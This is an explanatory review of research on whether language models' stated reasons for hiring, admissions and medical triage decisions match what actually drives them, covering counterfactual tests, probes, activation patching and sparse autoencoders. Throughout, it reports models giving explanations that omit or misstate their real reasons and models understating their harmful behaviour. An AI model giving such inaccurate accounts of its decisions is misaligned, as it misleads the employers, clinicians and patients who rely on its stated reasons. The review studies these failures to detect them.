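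The researchers' definition counts a factor as cited even when the model's reasoning dismisses it as irrelevant. A model that wrote "her gender is not a factor" and then decided by gender would therefore appear to be open about using gender. This could matter for Grok 4.1 Fast, which brought up demographic details far more often than the other models. It mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it often called such details irrelevant.

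Random changes can also cause the opposite error, making a model look less open than it is. If 21 decisions changed against Spanish speakers by chance, then about 21 of the 68 changes in their favor were probably due to chance too. That leaves about 47 that Spanish caused, and the model had no reason to cite Spanish in the other changed pairs. Its reasoning cited Spanish in 11.8% of all the changed pairs, or about 10. Even if all 10 were among the 47, the rate would be about 22%, which is still below the threshold, so the result for Spanish doesn't change. But with the same counts, this adjustment could raise a measured rate of 20% to 38%, which is above the threshold.

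#### When the omitted factor is relevant

A factor omitted from the model's stated reasons may still be legitimate. Speaking Spanish could be useful to an employer with Spanish-speaking customers, although this job description didn't ask for it. In the study's published example, the edit also added experience translating documents, and the reasoning in favor of the applicant did cite her bilingualism.

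The researchers then compared Spanish with French, German and Mandarin in four other models. Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5 points. French and German had little effect, and Mandarin had a clear effect in only one model. This suggests the models may respond partly to ethnicity rather than to language skills. But each comparison used only 200 résumés, and none of the languages passed the full procedure.

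English proficiency had a much larger effect in hiring. It raised the interview rate by 21.5 percentage points, and 79% of the responses cited it. It therefore doesn't appear among the hidden factors, even though an employer hiring programmers might want to know how much it matters.

### Comparing each fact's effect with how often the model cites it

An explanation can also be unfaithful by citing facts that made no difference. To detect both kinds of error, Matton and colleagues calculate two numbers for each fact in a question. One is its effect on the answers, averaged over the altered versions of the question:

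Effect = Σ P(answer) × log [P(answer) / Q(answer)]

P is the probability of an answer after the change, and Q is its probability before. In the nurse example, swapping the genders gives an effect of 0.70 × log(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × log(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. The effect would be zero if the answers hadn't changed. The other number is the share of explanations that present the fact as an influence, which was zero for gender. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two numbers across all the facts in the question.

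The researchers applied this to 30 questions from medical licensing exams, removing one fact at a time and collecting 50 answers to each version. Average faithfulness was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The intervals are wide (0.01 to 0.59 for Claude), so the order of the models is uncertain.

In one question, a 19-year-old woman comes to the emergency department after collapsing at cheerleading practice. She insists that she is fat, and she refuses fluids and meals. The model has to choose her long-term treatment.

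| Fact | Effect on Claude's answers | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

Claude never cited the fact with the largest effect. However, the sentence that describes the patient as alert and oriented also describes her as anorexic. If the edit removed the whole sentence, much of the effect could come from losing that clue to the diagnosis, and the result would be weak evidence of whether Claude's explanations were faithful.

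The researchers also found a misleading reason for abstaining. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o almost always declined to choose when asked whether a rich man or a low-income man was "generally incompetent", and their explanations cited the ambiguity of the question. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, both models often picked one of the men, although the question was just as ambiguous. Similarly, a screening model that declares a tie and gives "equally qualified" as the reason may be reacting to a demographic cue.

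#### Deleting the reasons a model gives

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a simpler test on 150 medical exam questions. Six models, mostly open-weight, listed concepts as the basis for each answer. Deleting a single cited concept from the question changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. The researchers conclude that the answers didn't depend on most of the cited concepts.

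That conclusion is too strong because, as with the deletions in Srirag and colleagues' triage conversations, the remaining text may be enough to produce the same answer even if the model had used the deleted part. This may also explain why deletions changed correct answers less often (21%) than incorrect ones (40%), since correct answers probably had more evidence supporting them.

Random variation in a model's answers is another problem, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that faithfulness tests should allow for it. In Bolla and colleagues' study, models that often changed their answers when the question was unedited also changed them more often after concepts were deleted, so an erratic model could appear more faithful. The study's worked example counts three concepts as influential, including DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, but the printed case description names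 neither of these two, so it is unclear what the researchers deleted.

Removing all the stated reasons together avoids the problem of overlapping evidence. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes such a test for matching patients to clinical trials. When a model ruled a patient ineligible, the researchers edited the record so that none of the stated obstacles applied. GPT-4.1 reversed its decision in 65.0% of the valid cases and GPT-5 in 59.5%. If the stated obstacles had been the only ones, both figures should have been close to 100%. The models' explanations may have been true but left out other reasons for the decisions.

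### Asking a model for its own weights

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can report how much weight it gives each attribute by training new preferences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 shoppers, each with random weights for five attributes of a product. One shopper, Macbeth, was buying a condo and gave different weights to attributes such as its size and ceiling height. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each shopper without showing the models the weights.

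The models then made new choices for each shopper, and the researchers used those choices to estimate how much weight the models gave each attribute. In separate conversations, the models reported these weights themselves. The correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which hadn't learned the preferences, it was 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people want in a condo can't explain the result.

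Training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to about 0.75. It also helped with preferences the researchers hadn't trained into the models, raising GPT-4o's correlation from 0.46 to 0.71. A correlation of 0.75 still leaves almost half of the variation in the weights unexplained. Correlation also ignores scale, so a model that reported every weight as ten times its true size could still score 1.

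An evaluator could run the same comparison on a real screener, for example by checking Gemini's reported weights for freelancers' experience and price against the weights Hoffmann and colleagues estimated by regression.

Models can report their weights for a specific choice fairly well, but they are much worse at predicting their general behavior. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) described situations in the abstract and asked models how they would behave. Their direct answers had an average correlation of only 0.04 with what they did. The correlation rose to 0.22 when models were asked to choose between two situations, and it was 0.16 when they were asked about AI assistants in general, so much of what they knew may not have been specific to themselves. The models also understated their harmful behavior. A hiring manager who asks a model how often polished writing sways it should therefore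 expect a poor answer.

### Asking what would reverse the decision

A model can also explain a decision by naming a change that would reverse it. Suppose it rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as high-risk for heart disease, and its explanation is that it would have rated him low-risk at 110. A clinician can check this by entering the same case with 110 in a new conversation. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) used checks of this kind and found that the results depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation.

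A change that reverses the decision reveals little about it if a much smaller change would have done the same. If the model would also have rated the man low-risk at 133, its answer of 110 greatly overstates how much his blood pressure has to fall. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) measured this overshoot in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, using datasets small enough to test every possible case. The heart disease dataset has 1,936 combinations of age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol.

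When the researchers asked for any change that would reverse the prediction, OpenAI's o3 always succeeded, but its changes on heart disease were larger than the smallest one that would have worked, on average by half the full range of the data. When they asked for the smallest change, this excess nearly disappeared, but only about 40% of o3's changes reversed the prediction. It found the smallest change in 17.5% of the heart disease cases, compared with an average of 14.9% across seven models and three datasets.

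The models may have failed because they didn't try to predict their own behavior. In the 30 chains of thought the researchers read, DeepSeek-R1 70B often wrote as if another model had made the prediction. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on classifying film reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another. With each doubling in model size, the share of edits that reversed the model's own answer rose by 12 percentage points. The researchers didn't measure the distance to the nearest successful edit. Asking the models to identify the key evidence first made their explanations more plausible, because the edits looked more like human reasoning, but less faithful, because fewer of the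 edits reversed the model's answer.

### Using explanations to predict decisions

An incomplete explanation can still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its decision in a similar case. Their 18 models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the 7,000 pairs of cases included patients who might have heart disease and employees who might quit. The two cases in most pairs differed in one or two details. Another LLM acted as the observer and predicted the second decision, once with the explanation and once without it. The measure is

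Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 70% to 80%, it removes a third of the errors, so the gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33%. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The researchers varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer, and they reached the same conclusion when they used chains of thought instead.

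Part of this gain could come from any sensible explanation of the answer, even one by a model with no access to how the decision was made. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. So a model's explanations do seem to contain some information specific to its own decisions, but another model's explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

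Some explanations made the predictions worse. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men.

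In most of the tasks, these failures were linked more to relevant details than to protected characteristics. When models predicted people's incomes, a change in education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but a change in race, sex or age didn't. The models may simply have had trouble describing how they used complicated information. A recruiter can therefore treat a stated reason as a reasonable guess about what the screener will do with a similar applicant, but it isn't enough to rule out that the screener used other information.

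### Faithful explanations with bad reasons

A model can describe its reasons accurately and still have bad ones. Suppose the model rates the woman with crushing chest pain, whose daughter drove her to the hospital, as able to wait and explains that someone so ill would have come by ambulance. The explanation is faithful, because the model rates her as high-risk when the note mentions an ambulance. But the reason is bad, because how she arrived is irrelevant to how urgently she needs care.

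Some real explanations openly include reasons that many people would dispute. In university admissions, Grok 4.1 Fast cited applicants' demographic background as a point in their favor because it "adds diversity value". A faithfulness test can't determine whether a university may consider demographic background, because that is a question of law and values.

The chest pain patient is safer with the faithful explanation than with a false one. A busy nurse might have accepted a false explanation that the patient's pain was probably muscular, but a nurse who reads that the patient can wait because she came by car can see the mistake and overrule the model.

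## Looking inside the model for the information it uses

The tests described so far change the prompt and record the model's output. Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, can also examine how the model computes its output from the prompt. An LLM represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and revises them in a series of steps called layers. The last layer's activations determine the probability of each possible next token.

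| Technique | Claim it can support | Needs the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | A word or field accounts for a certain share of the output, compared with a chosen baseline | Often not |
| Probe | Someone can read a piece of information from the activations | Yes |
| Intervention | Changing certain activations changes the decision | Yes |

### Shapley values

Input attribution divides the credit for one output among the inputs. A common way to do this is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share out the winnings of a team game:

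φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the model's output when it receives only the inputs in the set S. The sum covers every set that leaves out input i. The result is the average amount that input i adds to the output, over all possible orders of adding the inputs one by one.

Suppose a patient has low oxygen saturation and a fast heart rate, and a model gives these probabilities of an emergency:

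| | Normal heart rate | Fast heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal oxygen | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Low oxygen | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Low oxygen adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.70 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.55. The fast heart rate adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its value is 0.25. The two values sum to 0.80, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.90.

The values depend on what replaces a missing input. The table uses normal readings as the baseline. If the evaluator deletes the readings instead, the model might rate a patient with no recorded vital signs as higher risk, and give 0.30 with neither reading, 0.60 with either one and 0.90 with both. Each reading then has a value of 0.30, although the model, the patient and the final answer are the same.

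Deletion tests can miss correlated inputs, such as "oxygen 84%" and "lips are blue" in the same note. Shapley values handle these better because they divide the credit equally between the two. But they require the model's output for combinations that rarely occur, such as a patient with blue lips and perfect oxygen. The number of combinations also grows quickly, from 4,096 for 12 fields to over a billion for 30, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

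### Reading information with a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. A typical one is

P(emergency) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w and b are weights learned from labeled cases, and σ converts the result into a probability. If the probe does well on new cases, the activations contain information about emergencies.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, using 400 patient messages and vignettes. Physicians had labeled 144 of these as hazards. The best probe separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98, but the model's own answers flagged only 45% of the hazards. They conclude that the model has near-perfect knowledge but fails to act on it.

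This conclusion is too strong. The 45% comes from a keyword search of the model's answers, and a better search raised it to 73%. The probe also had the advantage of learning from the physicians' labels. The hazards the physicians labeled included privacy concerns and missed prescriptions, which a model could handle sensibly without using the urgent phrases that counted as a detection.

The mix of cases made the probe's task easier. Half were vignettes written by a physician, 66% of which were hazards, and half were real messages, 6% of which were hazards. A probe that could only distinguish vignettes from real messages would have an AUROC of about 0.83. Even in the first of the model's 28 layers, a probe reached 0.96, so much of the information was probably available from the words alone.

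### Information that is present but unused

Suppose a layer has just two activations. The first is 1 for women and 0 for men, and the second rises with the severity of the illness. A probe can identify every patient's sex from the first activation. But if the later layers use only the second to choose a triage level, changing the first never affects the level. The model might use the first only to choose between "she" and "he" in its answer.

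Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, found something similar in requests for help with workplace writing. A small Llama model's activations contained information about the gender suggested by the name at the end of a request, but changing the name did not consistently affect the responses. Hedges and other wording more common among women did affect them. However, most of the tests of responses used GPT-4, so the two findings about names may come from different models.

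*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against assuming that information controls a model's output because a probe can decode it. If a probe can decode a patient's race from a triage model's activations, that is a reason to test whether race affects the triage level, but it doesn't show that race has an effect.

### Replacing activations

An intervention changes some activations while the model is running and measures the effect on the output. In the notation that *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) uses, the effect is the difference between

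F(o) and F(do(o ← õ))

where F is the model's behavior, o is the original activation and õ is the value the researcher forces it to take. In activation patching, õ comes from another run of the same model on a different prompt.

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, used patching to change patients' gender in the open model OLMo-7B. When they asked it to invent a patient with multiple sclerosis, it described a woman 94% of the time. They then did the following:

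1. They ran the model on "The patient is Male" and saved the activations for "Male" at layer 18.
2. They doubled those activations.
3. They ran the original request again and pasted the doubled activations over those for the last part of "multiple sclerosis".

After the patch, every invented patient was a man. The patch worked only when the researchers doubled the activations, making them stronger than those the model had produced itself. To change race, they had to patch several neighboring layers at once, and even then the change was less reliable.

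They also removed gendered words from 1,000 hospital summaries of patients with anxiety and assigned a gender by patching. The model predicted a risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often for women than for men. Stating the gender in the prompt gave a difference of 3.6 points, so ordinary counterfactual pairs would have led to the same conclusion with much less work. Between Black and white patients, the gap was 8.3 points with patching and 4.3 points with the race stated in the prompt, but the patched result varied widely between four versions of the prompt (±5.8 points).

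### Sparse autoencoders

Each activation usually helps to represent many different things, so examining the numbers one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of "features", most of which are zero for any given token:

z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

h ≈ W₂z + b₂

Here h is the list of activations and z is the list of feature strengths. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ so that the second line reproduces h closely with few active features. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the text that activates it most strongly. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* explains that each layer needs its own autoencoder, so the features describe only one stage of the calculation.

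Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, searched two Gemma 2 models for features that predict a patient's race. They used hospital discharge summaries, only 4.3% of which mentioned race. In the larger model, the most predictive feature distinguished Black from white patients with an AUROC of 0.72. It responded to phrases such as "African American", but features of this kind also responded to mentions of cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds.

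When the researchers strengthened this feature, the share of patients the model considered at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening features for white patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points. The first feature also responds to gunshot wounds and fights with police, so it may carry information about violence as well as race. Some of the increase it produced might therefore have nothing to do with race, though the researchers describe the edit as making a patient "more Black".

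Turning the features off was less effective in realistic tasks. Ahsan and Wallace added "African-American" or "white" to real hospital summaries and asked models about the risk of conditions such as uterine fibroids. They also varied race in cases about pain medication. In all five combinations of task and model, race shifted the balance between yes and no. Turning off seven to nine race-related features left the racial gap unchanged in three combinations and narrowed it only slightly in the other two. Comparing the counterfactual pairs had revealed an effect that these features didn't explain, perhaps because the models represent race in many places at once. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five combinations.

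#### Misleading labels

Ahsan and Wallace found that a feature publicly labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" often responded to mentions of heart valve replacements. Another, labeled as being about highway development, responded to mentions of blood vessels and dialysis, probably because of words such as "bypass". An evaluator who trusted these labels might wrongly conclude that a triage model was using information about cars.

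Plausible feature labels can also be wrong. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tested features that seemed to represent reasoning. Adding a few associated words to unrelated text strongly activated most of them. A feature labeled "chest pain" might likewise respond to "chest" in "chest of drawers", so an evaluator should test it on such phrases first.

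### Correcting missed hazards

Basu and colleagues also tested whether interventions could get models to catch hazards they had missed. They used Qwen and Steerling-8B, which was designed with 33,732 labeled concepts that a user can adjust. The table gives the best result for each method.

| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
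| Steerling, random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, patching at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The last two edits pushed the activations towards their average for hazards that the model had caught. They worked only when the push was strong. At a weaker setting, they did about as well as steering in a random direction. The results cover only the hazards, not new false alarms among the 256 harmless cases, so it isn't clear whether the edits made Qwen better at telling hazards from harmless cases or just more likely to flag any case.

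The sparse autoencoder edit changed no answers in either direction, which is suspicious. Replacing activations with an imperfect reconstruction should normally change a few answers, even if the chosen features are useless. The edit may never have taken effect, although Basu and colleagues suggest instead that later layers compensated for it.

### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real information technology résumés with names that suggested different races and genders. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. In a simple version of the task, the racial gap in interview rates was at most about 2 percentage points in all four open models.

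The researchers then added an employer's name and location and a description of its culture. With details from Meta's careers page, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favor of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Asking these commercial models to reason first eliminated the gap, but it returned when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

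#### How the edit works

Karvonen and Marks took a separate set of short scenarios and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages gives a direction, u, for race or gender. For each direction, they changed every activation list v, at every layer and token, to

v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

The product v · u measures how far v lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If Black applicants average 2 on this measure and white applicants average 4, the edit sets everyone to 3. Later layers then can't use that measure to tell the groups apart, though information about race could remain in other directions.

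The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. It requires access to the weights, so the researchers could apply it only to the open models.

#### Side effects

To check for damage, they used MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

| Model | Score before the edit | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
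| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

The choice of replacement value matters here, as it does for Shapley values. Setting the measure to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

In settings where the models had shown no bias, the edit changed the overall acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points. Neither this figure nor the exam scores show whether the edited models still chose the better-qualified applicants. To find out, an employer would need to retest the model after the edit, adding and removing applicants' qualifications.

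### Tracing symptoms and diagnoses

Most studies that look inside models making hiring and medical decisions trace race or gender. For triage, tracing relevant information is at least as important, and a few studies have begun to do this.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes an example from Anthropic's research on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a pregnant patient's symptoms, the model activated a feature for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication involving high blood pressure. That feature activated features for other signs of the condition, and the model suggested asking about visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia feature, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis. The model was therefore using a possible diagnosis to choose the question, at least in this case.

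In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on 11 open models. They used up to 8,617 discharge summaries, sorted by main diagnosis into 17 broad groups such as circulatory and respiratory disease. In the Qwen family, the best single feature for a group identified its summaries with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92. These features detected more than disease names, since only two or three of the ten best for each group responded to a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction".

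The researchers then asked each model to choose the right group and added the activations associated with the correct one. This raised the probability of the correct answer by 4 to 8 percentage points in the five Qwen-family models, but by only 0.1 to 1.9 points in the six Gemma models. The interval included zero for two of the Gemma models. In most of the models, random changes of the same size had less effect.

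The effect of an edit depended much more on its location than we would expect from the probe results. In one Qwen model, edits at the most responsive layers shifted the probability by up to 28 points, compared with 2 points at other layers where the diagnosis was just as easy to read.

Adding the right answer shows that later layers can respond to it, but not that they normally rely on it. Pushing in the opposite direction lowered the probability of the correct answer, which is somewhat better evidence that they do. The groups also describe types of disease rather than urgency, so the study doesn't show how a model decides who can wait. Little similar work seems to exist on job qualifications, such as finding the activations that respond to a required certificate.

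### When an internal test is worth running

To find out whether a particular fact changes a decision, an evaluator should normally start with a counterfactual pair. This method tests the model as the employer or hospital will use it, and it works on models whose weights are secret.

An internal test can help when the result of a paired comparison has more than one explanation. Karvonen and Marks added a college affiliation to résumés without names. Models favored applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Comparing the résumés couldn't show whether the models were responding to race or to something else about the colleges. Editing the models' internal activations along a direction computed from other texts, in which the groups differed by race, removed most of the gap. This suggests that race was a large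 part of the cause, although the direction might also carry some information about prestige.

Internal tests can also help locate a failure, for example by showing whether a triage model missed an emergency or detected it but still chose the wrong answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used probes on three small open models and 60 cases, and found that information about an emergency weakened before the models answered. The probes' AUROCs were 0.95 to 1.00 while the models processed the patient's description, but 0.87, 0.84 and 0.53 when the models chose a lettered answer.

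The drop suggests the problem lies in choosing the answer, so a hospital might try another answer format before adding medical guidance to the prompt. But the evidence is incomplete. When the researchers edited features linked to the answer format in one model, at most 2 of its 60 answers changed. The model whose probe fell to 0.53, close to guessing, still got 75% of the lettered questions right, so it was probably using information about the patient in a form the probe couldn't detect.
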